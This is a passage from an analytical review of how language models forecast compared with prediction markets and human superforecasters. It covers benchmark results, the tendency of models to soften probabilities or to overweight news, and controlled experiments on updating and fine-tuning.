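The 442 significant losers could also include entries that exactly copied the older price, because ForecastBench scores forecasts against the newer one. The leaderboard count, in which three quarters of entries fail to beat a copier, is fairer to the entries, but it doesn't account for luck.

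### The two that beat the price

Cassi's system scored 5.67 points above the copier's line, and the superforecasters 4.67 above it. Dominus argues that their uncorrected p-values deserve attention because other people had singled them out before the analysis began. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human comparison from the start, but a weaker one for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi because it had topped a long leaderboard, so luck may have played a part in the choice.

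Even so, Cassi and the superforecasters both seem to add information. On the 57 resolved market questions that the superforecasters answered, they had a Brier score of 0.083, against the market's 0.100. Both also beat the newer price, so Cassi cannot have gained its lead just by looking up the latest price on the day. It could have gained something by combining prices from several platforms, which would be a useful skill but a different one from judging the event. Manifold, one of ForecastBench's sources, uses play money, and a real-money market on the same event may well be more accurate.

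Some other entries stay very close to the market. Among the top 30, one anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of a market price on 67% of questions, and several more were that close on over 40%. These entries may have copied the price, but on the many questions where it is already near 0 or 100%, any two sensible forecasters would give nearly the same answer. Outside teams also don't publish their prompts, so nobody can tell from the forecasts alone how the teams produced them.

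The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." When a price is right, a person who checks it gives the same forecast as one who copies it without thinking.

The near-tie at Metaculus, which Wilson reported again on 1 December, is harder to explain by copying. The bots there can't see the professionals' forecasts, although a bot that searches the web may still find a market price for the same event.

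### Softer than the market

A forecaster who has seen a market price can do worse than that price by pulling the forecast towards 50%. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) found signs that language models do this. Their live benchmark, Prophet Arena, takes events from Kalshi and gives every model the same news articles and current prices. They compared 23 models, some of them the same model with different settings, on 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025. About three quarters of the events were in sport.

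Most models followed the market prices closely but gave less extreme probabilities. Llama 4 Scout's forecasts were cautious even when traders were almost certain, while those of GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the price. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes went slightly above prices between 50% and 60%, but its forecasts were below the price when the price was high.

However, the researchers made this comparison only on markets that resolved Yes. Suppose traders say 95% and a model says 88%. The model scores worse than the traders if the event happens and better if it doesn't. Because the comparison leaves out the No outcomes, it always makes caution at high prices look like a mistake.

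Across the whole benchmark, however, all five models that Yang and colleagues highlight were better calibrated than the market. Their average gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies ranged from 0.041 to 0.067, compared with 0.069 for the market. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 against the market's 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. Some of the softening may therefore have been justified.

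Yang and colleagues simulated a bettor who put a dollar on each market, on whichever side was underpriced according to the model's forecast. Following GPT-5's forecasts lost money, returning 94 cents per dollar. The same rule applied to the market's own probabilities returned 90 cents, and the margins of error overlap.

In a smaller experiment on 100 events, models that saw only prices did almost as well on average as models that also saw news, although the news made their results more consistent. This fits the view that models rely on the price and gain little from the details of each event. But traders read the news too, so prices may already have reflected most of the useful information in it.

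On ForecastBench, the average entry did best against the market when the price was closest to 50%, as Dominus found. Softening, or pulling forecasts towards 50%, would produce this pattern because it barely changes forecasts that are already near 50%. Dominus suggests another explanation, that prices are easier to beat when traders are unsure because those prices have the least information behind them.

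The investment firm Bridgewater built a statistical correction for this softening into its AIA Forecaster in 2025, according to Flahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*. Even with the correction, the system was less accurate than the market consensus on heavily traded questions, so softening is probably not the only reason models do worse than markets.

### The Federal Reserve test

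If nobody could beat the market, staying close to its price would be the right policy. Interest rate decisions are a useful test because people seem to beat the market on them. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters continue to beat the market* quotes a *Financial Times* analysis that found superforecasters were on average 30% more accurate than futures markets about Fed decisions in 2024–2025. The company's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* reports that they also beat Polymarket over 25 central bank decisions, though in that comparison the company was scoring its own forecasters.

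In July 2026 the *Financial Times* added an AI forecasting system to the comparison. Good Judgment describes the test as a backtest on Fed decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to keep later information from the model. The AI did about as well as the market. Harford (2026), a columnist at the newspaper, likewise writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that AI systems don't beat the market on interest rate decisions but are no worse.

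The system's explanations suggest that it drew level by following the market. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it listed Polymarket and the CME FedWatch Tool, which derives probabilities from futures prices, as anchors for its "outside view", a phrase forecasters normally use for the base rate. A system that treats a price as a base rate may then adjust it for news the price already reflects. If it avoids that mistake by hardly adjusting at all, it can't correct the traders when they are wrong. The newspaper concluded that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs".

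The evidence for that verdict is thin. A model's explanation may not describe how it arrived at its number, and Harford remarks that language models, like human experts, are good at justifying themselves plausibly. The Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test can have covered little more than a dozen decisions. Many of those were hardly in doubt, so even a forecaster with excellent judgment would have had few chances to show it. Before the January 2026 meeting, for example, Kalshi's traders gave a 99% chance of no change, according to Angelo.

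Good Judgment's best example from the test is the Fed's rate cut of September 2025. The superforecasters held at 100% while the market was in the low 90s, and the AI dropped below 90% before returning to the market's level. If the AI was at 88% and the market at 92%, their Brier scores were 0.014 and 0.006, which are small penalties for doubting a cut that happened. If the Fed had not cut rates, the superforecasters would have scored 1, the worst possible result. The AI's error was also to move away from the market price towards 50%, as the models in Prophet Arena tended to do, rather than to stick to it.

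A forecaster who follows the market will also treat a case as an exception when the market wrongly does so. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, futures prices moved sharply to imply that the Fed would stop raising rates. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, because the Fed had not signalled that it would stop, and they were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to market trackers would have followed the traders. That is plausible, but the newspaper's test started more than a year and a half after the collapse, so it can't show what the AI would have done.

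### When caution becomes expensive

On ordinary questions, too much caution worsens a forecaster's scores so little that it can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a forecaster gives every piece of evidence half its proper weight, measured in log-odds. If the base rate is 5% and a minor piece of news has a likelihood ratio of 2, the right forecast is 9.5%. The cautious forecaster says 6.9%, which worsens the expected Brier score by less than 0.001.

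Then a break comes, with evidence strong enough to move the right forecast from 5% to 90%. The cautious forecaster makes only half of that move in log-odds and reaches 41%. The expected penalty is 0.24, about as much as on 360 of the quiet questions combined. The forecaster's habit is the same in both cases, and measuring it directly requires a controlled experiment in which the right answer is known.

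The expected penalty is much smaller when a model softens an up-to-date market price. If traders have already moved to 90% and the model says 80%, the expected penalty is only 0.01, because the price already reflects the break. The danger is greatest when the price is out of date or when there is no market to consult, as with many questions that a government or company might ask in private.

Prophet Arena gives some reason to think that models update too slowly. Several models were more accurate than the market well before events resolved, but the market became more accurate in the last hours, when traders took in breaking news faster. All the models relied on articles found by the same search system, so part of the delay may have come from the search rather than from how the models judged the articles.

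An average score can hide this sort of failure, as ForecastBench's ten-day-old prices show. Copying those prices instead of current ones adds only 0.0076 to a forecaster's Brier score. A gap of that size would appear if one question in 95 had jumped from 5% to 90% during the ten days and the rest had not moved. A system that copied the old prices would then have missed every jump and still scored at least as well as three quarters of the leaderboard.

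## The case that they see exceptions that are not there

Staying close to a given number protects a forecaster from rumours, but a model that searches the news can depart from the base rate even when a case is no different from the others. Reporters write about a possible ceasefire when talks begin, when a minister hints at a deal and when an analyst thinks one is near, but they rarely report that a day passed without one. A model that searches for news of a ceasefire therefore finds many arguments for change and few reports of nothing happening.

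Articles like these deserve little weight because they appear whether or not the event follows. Suppose reporters discuss the possibility of an event in 90% of the cases where it happens and 80% of the cases where it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, which should raise a base rate of 5% to 5.6%. A model that finds five such articles and treats each as independent evidence with a ratio of 1.5 multiplies the odds by 7.6 and forecasts 29%.

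In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) tested nine small and mid-sized open models on 216 resolved Polymarket questions, with and without a tool for searching old Reddit posts. Most of the entertainment questions asked whether a song would top the Billboard chart that week, and nearly all resolved No. Without search, the models stayed near that base rate and were usually right. With search, they found the excited posts that music forums produce about any plausible contender and counted them as evidence for Yes. On entertainment questions, search changed answers from right to wrong 31 more times than from wrong to right.

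Search still improved the overall Brier score of eight of the nine models, partly because of how the questions were chosen. Ye and colleagues kept only questions for which Reddit held strong evidence of the eventual outcome. They also balanced the set so that about half the answers were Yes, although 83% of the resolved markets they started from had resolved No. A general shift towards Yes hurts the score much less when half the answers are Yes than when most are No.

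### Five hundred questions, mostly No

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) measured the effect on questions with a more typical mix of outcomes. They gave two small open models, Qwen and Hermes, 500 ForecastBench questions that had already been resolved, only 15% of them as Yes. The models wrote queries to search 17.4 million news articles, kept the articles they rated relevant and then gave a probability. They saw only articles that a web crawler had saved in the 60 days before the forecast date, so later reports couldn't reveal the outcome.

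The average forecast was 20% on questions where a model kept no articles and 46% on questions where it kept three to five. But these are different questions, and events that attract more coverage may be more likely to happen. The table makes a fairer comparison, between the same model's forecasts on the same questions with and without search. The last column gives a common measure of discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen question that resolved Yes received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen question that resolved No.

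| Forecaster | Average forecast | Brier score | Yes ranked above No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen without search | 33% | 0.159 | 71% |
| Qwen with search | 49% | 0.250 | 72% |
| Qwen with search and a base-rate prompt | 39% | 0.184 | 74% |
| Hermes without search | 42% | 0.192 | 72% |
| Hermes with search | 48% | 0.226 | 75% |
| Always says 15% | 15% | 0.127 | 50% |

Search made Qwen's Brier score much worse, and both models did worse than a forecaster who always said 15%. Market prices had a Brier score of 0.074. Discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to questions that resolve Yes than to those that resolve No, still improved slightly, but Qwen's gain is too small to be strong evidence with only about 75 Yes questions.

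Both results can be true because discrimination depends only on the order of the forecasts. If search added 16 points to every forecast, the order would stay the same while nearly all the probabilities got worse. The Brier score equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. Qwen's forecasts were on average 18 points too high without search and 34 points too high with it. Squaring 0.18 and 0.34 gives 0.032 and 0.116, so the general rise in its forecasts accounts for about 0.083 of the 0.091 worsening in its score.

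Part of the rise seems to come from counting similar articles as separate evidence. Qwen's Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222 when it made one forecast from each article and one without any article, then gave the median. Qwen also made large errors on some questions where genuine coverage pointed to the wrong outcome, including reports of an apology letter from Ukraine's President Zelensky to Donald Trump. Lu and Zhang suggest that the model treats any evidence on the right topic as strong. They also found that fabricated articles move its forecasts.

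In the base-rate prompt, Qwen was told that most questions of this kind resolve No and that coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen. This version scored 0.184, which reversed nearly three quarters of the loss from adding search, but Qwen still did better without search. The improvement can't all be attributed to the prompt, because this version also kept fewer articles and applied a stricter test of relevance. Telling a model that most answers are No also reveals part of what it is supposed to judge.

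### Leaning towards Yes without any news

News can't explain the whole excess, because Qwen's average forecast was already 33% before it read anything. Larger models from 2024 also tended to forecast too high. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved Metaculus questions with some background but no search. On average their forecasts were too high by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points. Although three different companies built them, the models tended to be wrong about the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The questions themselves may raise forecasts in somewhat the same way news does, since people write them about events that seem possible.

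Models don't lean towards Yes on every subject. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that most of the models tested on future scientific advances leaned towards No, although GPT-5.4 leaned towards Yes. Their forecasts also placed advances later than they occurred. Lowering every forecast would therefore improve accuracy on some subjects but reduce it on others.

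### Rumours, headlines and changed meanings

Some false exceptions come from particular misreadings. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions from the first half of 2025, once on their own and once with up to ten news snippets from before each question opened. They describe three recurring errors:

- Recency bias is giving the latest headlines too much weight against the longer record.
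- Rumour anchoring is treating speculation as if it were a confirmed development.
- Definition drift is changing the meaning of the question to fit the articles. One model first read "MATS" correctly as an academic programme, then took it for the Mid-America Trucking Show after seeing the news.

One example of rumour anchoring comes from a question about whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model answered No with 85% confidence, citing precedent and the difficulty of changing policy. After reading headlines that a rise to 150% was likely, it switched to Yes with 65% confidence. The tariffs did not exceed 150% by the deadline. The headlines described only a possible rise, but Yes would have been correct only if the government had acted by then.

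Such cases show how news can mislead a model, but not how often. Averaged over the four models, news cut the share of correct answers from 63% to 49% in entertainment and from 68% to 58% in technology. It raised the share from 47% to 59% in finance and from 52% to 59% in sport. Each category had only 25 questions. GPT-5, the newest of the four, didn't lose accuracy in any category, and its average Brier score improved from about 0.23 to 0.21.

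*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compared models that saw only the latest news item with models that saw every item since an earlier forecast. The longer history brought no consistent improvement. Models that saw it often treated minor fluctuations as a trend and changed their forecasts when human forecasters had not.

### Reporting on the war in Ukraine

All the reporting on a subject can lean one way. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, July 2026) examined 65 Polymarket questions about whether one side would control a particular place in Ukraine by a given date. Only three resolved Yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini predicted the market price up to a week ahead.

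With only basic market data, the models' one-week predictions were on average 2.0 percentage points too far towards capture. Adding English-language news, a price chart, a war map and traders' comments raised the error to 3.4 points. When this material moved a prediction towards capture, the change was wrong 64–72% of the time. Adding such material did not worsen predictions in this way on questions about negotiations and sanctions.

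To test whether the models or the articles caused the errors, the researchers added Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose training data extended past the outcomes. Its predictions were much better overall, but when the English material pushed them towards capture, they moved the wrong way as often as the other models' did, which suggests that the articles were the cause. In the models' written reasoning, "if Russia succeeds" appeared 60 times and "if Ukraine succeeds" never appeared. Adding Ukrainian military sources lowered the average error only slightly, to 3.2 points.

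The bias is consistent but small. A rise of 1.4 points is far less than the 16 points that search added to Qwen's forecasts, and Khandoga and colleagues calculate that systematic bias explains only 2–9% of the models' squared error. They may be understating the bias, because they measured it against market prices, which were themselves 3.5 points too high compared with what happened. At a base rate of 5%, a rise of 1.4 points still implies a likelihood ratio of 1.3 for the material, when most of it should have lowered the forecasts.

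### The same test on newer models

An obvious objection is that most of these models are small or old. Lu and Zhang tested models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and accept that larger ones may be more sceptical. Li and colleagues found that, even without news, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters had a Brier score 0.024 better than one with 7 billion. Unlike the Claude models, however, the larger Qwen did not significantly beat the base rate.

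In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) tested ten stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 150 Kalshi markets with and without search, hiding the market prices. Although 73% of the markets resolved No, search improved every model's overall score. In politics, however, search worsened the scores of seven of the ten models. Without search, GPT-5.2's Brier score on political markets was almost the same as the market's, but with search it was 48% higher. There were only 30 political markets, and Lee and colleagues give no margins of error. They also don't report whether the mistakes leaned towards Yes, so some may not have been false exceptions.

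Leaked answers may also explain part of the overall gain, because the models searched the web after the outcomes were known, using a date filter to exclude later pages. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) tested such filters on 60 settled questions and found that the filtered results effectively revealed the outcome for 43% to 92% of them, depending on the search service.

To avoid leaking the outcomes, Tao and colleagues saved search results in September 2026, while 150 market questions were still open, and then gave the pages to several models. The pages improved every model's forecasts. GPT-5.6 Terra's Brier score fell from 0.260 to 0.217 and Claude Sonnet 5's from 0.279 to 0.244, while the market scored 0.176. The average forecast of the four main models was as well calibrated as the market price, so these models show no sign of the general inflation that Lu and Zhang found.

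The models had trouble telling which cases were exceptional. Their average forecast varied as widely as the market price but had only about half the market's discrimination. Given equal calibration, the simplest explanation is that the models moved slightly too far from base rates and the market not quite far enough, though 144 scored questions are too few to settle that. One question was whether ships would make more than 225 transits of the Panama Canal in a week when the canal's limits allowed at most 226. All the models had read about the limits, yet three put the chance between 43% and 60%, while the market price implied 6%.

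Missed information was a bigger problem than misreadings like that. Tao and colleagues used a model with access to the outcomes to examine the forecasts that did worst compared with the market. The model attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the forecasters had missed as to facts they had seen and misjudged.

Whether a model overreacts or underreacts to news can also depend on its harness, the software that runs it. Without its earlier forecasts or notes, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed its forecast by an average of 8.4 percentage points after each new batch of news. That was more than the market price moved, and the change was in the market's direction only half the time. With its notes, it changed its forecast by an average of 4.5 points, less than the market price moved, and in the market's direction 59% of the time.

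*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, October 2026) tested eight still newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions as of 1 July. Search improved all eight. With search, the models' average Brier score went from worse than that of a constant 50% forecast to better on 41 questions, and from better to worse on 11. Most of the improvement remained when the models could search only pages saved before July, so leaks from later pages can't explain most of it.

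But 62% of these questions resolved Yes, so pushing forecasts towards Yes would have raised scores without any skill. A better check is a separate set of 300 Polymarket questions from March, only 22% of which resolved Yes. On those questions, searching an archive raised the scores of all three models tested by 0.5 to 2.3 points on the Brier Index. If news had inflated their forecasts as it did Qwen's, their scores should have fallen.

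Newer models still give too much weight to rumours on some questions. One of the 287 questions was whether India would launch an uncrewed test flight of its Gaganyaan spacecraft by 15 September. Every model put the chance at 40% or less when it had only the news archive, but four models put it between 50% and 75% when they could search the web. Two of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, cited a launch window relayed on social media and gave it more weight than a newer statement from the head of the programme, who expected a launch at the end of the year or later. India did not launch the flight by the deadline. Search slightly worsened the average score on the 15 geopolitics questions, but that is too few questions to show much.

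Following the news can also correct a forecast. Without search, the models gave a 60–83% chance that the Bank of Korea would leave interest rates unchanged in July, as it had at many meetings in a row. After finding reports of a split vote and rising inflation, they all put the chance at 30% or less, and the bank raised rates.

### What divides the three views

People who think models judge exceptions well can cite the Bank of Korea case, while people who think models see false exceptions can cite the Gaganyaan case. They disagree partly about whether models give evidence the right weight. Forecasts should move less than Bayes' rule requires if models stay too close to their starting number, and more if they see false exceptions. Only controlled experiments can show directly which is happening.

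Whether models find real breaks is a separate question. A model could weigh every article it found perfectly and still miss a break because it never found the one that mattered, or because nobody had written it yet. Testing this requires cases where the old pattern ended and similar cases where it held.

The views also differ on whether training fixes either fault. Recalibration could undo much of the general rise in Qwen's forecasts without any training, but it adjusts two equally confident forecasts by the same amount, even if only one of them rests on a rumour.

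## Do models weigh evidence correctly in controlled experiments?

In a controlled experiment, the researcher specifies the process that produces the data, so Bayes' rule gives the correct size of every update and the researcher can score each answer individually. If a computer generates new numbers for each test, the model also can't have seen the answers in training. By contrast, nobody can say exactly how far a report about ceasefire talks should move a forecast, even after the question resolves.

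### Forecasting demand

Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen published a suitable experiment in 2011. The subject plays a manager who forecasts next week's demand for a product. Demand is an underlying level plus random noise, and the level may drift from week to week. When demand comes in above the forecast, the manager must decide how much of the surprise is noise, which won't carry over to next week, and how much is a lasting change in the level. Mistaking noise for a lasting change is a small false exception, and the opposite mistake is a small missed break.

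The right decision depends on W, the variance of the weekly drift divided by the variance of the noise. Let *k* be the share of each surprise that the best possible manager adds to the forecast. If all variances are in units of the noise variance, this manager's uncertainty about the level is *k* just after seeing a week's demand. By the following week it has grown to *k* + W, because the level has drifted again. The next surprise combines that uncertainty with one unit of new noise, and the manager should absorb only the part that comes from the level:

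*k* = (*k* + W) ÷ (*k* + W + 1)

Multiplying out gives *k*² + W*k* − W = 0, and therefore

*k* = (√(W² + 4W) − W) ÷ 2

In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) reran the experiment with language models in place of people. In the stable setting the level never changed, so W and the best share were both 0. In the unstable setting the standard deviation of the weekly drift was 40 units, four times that of the noise, so W was 16 and the best share was (√320 − 16) ÷ 2, or 0.94. Each model simulated 67 managers for 50 rounds and saw the latest 30 weeks of demand before each forecast.

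Suppose the forecast was 500 and actual demand was 520. The table shows what each forecaster would predict next if it adjusted its forecast by its typical share of the error.

| Forecaster | Share absorbed, stable | Next forecast | Share absorbed, unstable | Next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule | 0% | 500 | 94% | 519 |
| People | 59% | 512 | 89% | 518 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 40% | 508 | 52% | 510 |
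| Llama 3.3 70B | 36% | 507 | 71% | 514 |
| GPT-4 | 16% | 503 | 33% | 507 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15% | 503 | 26% | 505 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8% | 502 | 21% | 504 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 502 | 20% | 504 |

All the models adjusted their forecasts when they should have left them unchanged, and adjusted too little when nearly all of the surprise was going to last. The benchmark of zero in the stable setting is slightly too strict, because it assumes an endless record. A manager who has seen only 30 weeks should average them, which gives the latest week a weight of one thirtieth, or about 3%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini gave it 8%, which is not far above that.

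Most of the models' avoidable error came from reacting too little to real change in the unstable setting. If GPT-4 applied exactly these shares every week, its typical error would be 55 units in that setting, where the best possible is 42, and 10.4 units in the stable setting, where the best possible is 10. People's avoidable error came mostly from reacting too much to noise in the stable setting, where their shares imply a typical error of 11.9 units. In the unstable setting, their shares imply almost the minimum error.

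Massey and Wu found that people give too little weight to how stable the setting is, and the same was true of most of these models. The share should have risen by 94 percentage points between the two settings, but it rose by only 35 points for Llama, 30 for people, 17 for GPT-4 and 12 for GPT-4o mini. In several other experiments that Zhang and colleagues reran, Llama often responded to uncertainty by repeating one number, which would work poorly in a setting that keeps changing.

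These results are outdated. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and Zhang and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A current model that can run code could estimate W from the 30 weeks of data and apply the formula.

### Series that return to their average

Other experiments use autoregressive series, in which each value keeps a fixed fraction of the previous value's distance from the average, called the persistence, and adds a new random shock. At a persistence of 0 the series is pure noise, and at 1 every shock lasts forever. If the persistence is 0.2 and the latest value is 50 above average, the best forecast for the next value is 10 above average. A forecaster who thinks the persistence is 0.6 will predict 30 above average, overreacting to the latest value.

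In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) showed models charts of such series, 100 for each of six levels of persistence, and calculated the persistence implied by the models' forecasts. For the next value, forecasts from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied persistence close to the true level. Forecasts from the smaller GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash implied too much persistence, especially when the true level was low, as people's forecasts usually do.

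The large models did worse in two variations. They too overestimated persistence when they had to forecast five steps ahead. They also overestimated it for the next value when the instructions described the kind of process that had produced the series, although the same description did not change people's forecasts. This is strange, since the description should have made the task easier. Bini and colleagues suggest that extra information can overload a model.

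The five-step result may overstate the models' error. The researchers in effect calculate the assumed persistence by taking the fifth root of the weight that a forecast gives to the current value. On pure noise that weight should be zero, but a weight of just 5% implies a persistence of 0.55, so a small error in the forecast becomes a large error in the measure. The models are also from 2023 and 2024, although the paper's current version is from January 2026.

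A somewhat newer model, Qwen3-32B, overreacted even one step ahead. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, gave it the same kind of series as lists of numbers and had it forecast each value twice, first two steps ahead and then one step ahead. If the second forecast reacts correctly to the new number, the size of the revision does not predict the remaining error. But on pure noise, the outcome fell short of the new forecast by an average of 0.46 units for each unit that Qwen raised its forecast. At a persistence of 1, the shortfall was 0.26 units.

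The question's wording may explain part of this. Gao and colleagues asked for the change from the latest value instead of the next value itself. A model that always answers "no change" repeats the latest value, noise included, and on pure noise that would produce a shortfall of 0.5, close to Qwen's. But the wording can't explain everything, because at a persistence of 1 "no change" is the best possible answer and the shortfall should be zero. Random scatter in the forecasts could also contribute, because a forecast that is too high by chance both enlarges the revision and makes the outcome fall short.

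Qwen's forecasts on pure noise were poor. The best forecast for such a series is always its average, which was zero, but Qwen's forecasts had a standard deviation of 19, almost as large as the series' own standard deviation of 20.

### Training the overreaction away

Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen, meaning they trained the finished model further, on about 30,000 series, each paired with the mathematically correct forecast. They adjusted a small set of added parameters, typically less than 1% of the model's size. The training cost a few hundred dollars. Afterwards, the shortfall on new series was between 0.00 and 0.07 at all six levels of persistence, and the researchers could not distinguish it from zero at any level.

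The one-step forecasts did improve. On pure noise, their standard deviation fell from 19 to 4, which would reduce the typical error from about 27.5 to 20.4, when the minimum is 20. But the two-step forecasts on the same series still averaged 6 and had a standard deviation of 12, although the correct forecast was always zero. The shortfall measure hardly reflects this because it includes only one-step errors. The test series also had the same six levels of persistence as the training series, so the experiment doesn't show that Qwen learned to judge an unfamiliar process.

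Instructions worked less well than training. Telling Qwen it was a sophisticated rational investor changed almost nothing, and an explicit warning against extrapolating recent trends reduced the overreaction but did not remove it.

Real data gave a more mixed result. Gao and colleagues asked Qwen to forecast next month's return for companies in the S&P 500 from their last twelve monthly returns, without names or dates. Before fine-tuning, each extra percentage point of return last month raised the forecast by 0.39 points. In the actual data, an extra point was followed by a return about 0.05 points lower the next month, a difference small enough that it may be chance. After Qwen was fine-tuned on actual returns, each extra point lowered its forecast by 0.12 points. Fine-tuning reduced the error in how Qwen weighed last month's return by more than four fifths, but Qwen now expected too large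 a reversal.

The training data ran from 2001 to 2011 and the test data from 2016 to 2024. If reversals were stronger in the earlier period, Qwen learned a pattern that had weakened by the test period. Fine-tuning on past data can correct how a model reacts to evidence while also teaching it an outdated base rate.

Fine-tuning also made Qwen's forecasts far too optimistic. Before fine-tuning, they averaged 1.1% a month, the same as actual returns in the test. Afterwards they averaged 2.9% a month, which compounds to about 41% a year. Gao and colleagues present the exercise as a successful correction, and it did mostly correct the model's reaction to recent returns, but anyone using the forecasts would also have had to correct their average level.

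### Anchors, base rates and the status quo

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, November 2026) reports experiments on much newer models. The main tests covered GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of reasoning effort, and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and the small Qwen3-8B.

One experiment measured anchoring by asking models to estimate factual quantities after showing them a number that was either 1.5 times the true answer or two thirds of it. In one version, the instructions said the number came from an unrelated random number generator, so it deserved no weight. Jhang's anchoring index is 0 if the anchor makes no difference and 1 if the estimates differ by as much as the anchors do.

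Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.95. If the true answer was 100, that corresponds to estimates of about 147 after the high anchor and 68 after the low one. The index for gpt-oss-120b was 0.04, which corresponds to estimates of about 102 and 98. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices. Whether language models anchor on irrelevant numbers therefore depends on the model, and partly on how the researcher asks. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen's index fell to 0.34, but gpt-oss's rose to 0.20.

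A low index is weaker evidence that a model resists anchoring if the model already knows the answer. In a preliminary check, GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash knew so many of the answers that Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for them. Forecasters don't already know the answers to real forecasting questions. Anchors in forecasting also differ from random numbers because a base rate or market price deserves a lot of weight. A model that ignores random numbers may still stay too close to a base rate or market price after the facts have changed.

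The base-rate experiment comes closer to forecasting. Like the earlier example of border disputes, each problem gave a base rate, here 1%, 10% or 30%, and the frequency of a sign in true and false cases. People often neglect the base rate in such problems. All six set-ups, even the one with Qwen3-8B, were nearly perfect when they gave a single answer, so Jhang could not use the problems to look for base-rate neglect.

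Those problems presented the numbers in a table-like format. In a follow-up, Jhang wrote similar problems as short stories and gave them to five models, four of which answered without extended reasoning. The table shows their average errors when they answered in percentages, pooled across four ways of asking the question.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
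| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 0.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | No | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 19.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 120B | No | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 32.9 |

In 14 of its 32 answers, Qwen gave a number that matched one of the percentages in the story, so it may have been copying a percentage instead of combining them. Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models, since gpt-oss and Nemotron both have about 120 billion parameters. Reasoning seems to matter more. In a later test, four models without extended reasoning had an average error of 5.1 points when they answered directly and 0.8 points when instructed to work through the arithmetic. With only eight stories, the exact figures may be imprecise, but the gap between gpt-oss and the rest is very large.

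Jhang also tested for a preference for the status quo, which could make a forecaster miss changes. The models read descriptions of 32 everyday choices between two options and gave the probability that one option was better for the person concerned. Some versions described one option as the current arrangement, but said that it had been chosen by chance and that switching cost nothing. Neither this label nor marking one option as the default had a confirmed effect on any model. Advice from someone who had looked into the person's circumstances changed the answers substantially, as it should.

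This is mildly reassuring, although failing to confirm an effect doesn't rule out a small one. The experiment also assigned its labels at random, so a model could score perfectly by ignoring them. Forecasting is harder in politics and economics, where the status quo usually continues and deserves weight. The mistake there is to keep giving it the same weight once the reasons for doing so have gone.

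### Revising real forecasts

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* applies the same idea to real questions. No formula gives the right update for these, so the study uses the Metaculus crowd as the standard. Across 1,613 pairs of questions and news items, it compares how a model's forecast changed after the news with how the crowd's forecast changed over the same period. The six models were small, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters.

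When the researchers sorted each change in forecast into up, down or unchanged, the models agreed with the crowd 21–35% of the time. Guessing at random among the three labels would produce agreement 33% of the time, so these figures don't support the researchers' claim that the models often moved in the right direction. The researchers also report that the models moved much too little. The models did better when asked only which way the news should move the forecast, rather than for probabilities, and the best of them agreed with the crowd 49% of the time.

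The scoring may partly explain the low agreement. The models stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, but any movement in the crowd's forecast counted as a change. If the crowd went from 60% to 62%, a model that sensibly left its score at 6 was marked wrong.

The evidence on the size of the models' changes is also weaker than it looks. Both of the study's measures square the difference between the model's change and the crowd's, so they don't show whether the model changed its forecast too little or too much. The researchers also compressed the crowd's probabilities, turning 60% into 57% and 90% into 70%. A model that moved from 60% to 90% along with the crowd would therefore appear to have moved more than twice as far as the crowd.

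The simpler question about direction provides better evidence that the models were too cautious. The models with 7 and 8 billion parameters leaned heavily towards "unchanged" on it. The smallest model erred the other way, often answering "up" when the crowd's forecast had fallen or stayed the same. Giving the models the crowd's forecast as a reference brought no measurable improvement, even though the models on ForecastBench gained a lot from seeing a market price. This suggests that these models were too weak to provide much evidence about current forecasters.

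### From number series to news

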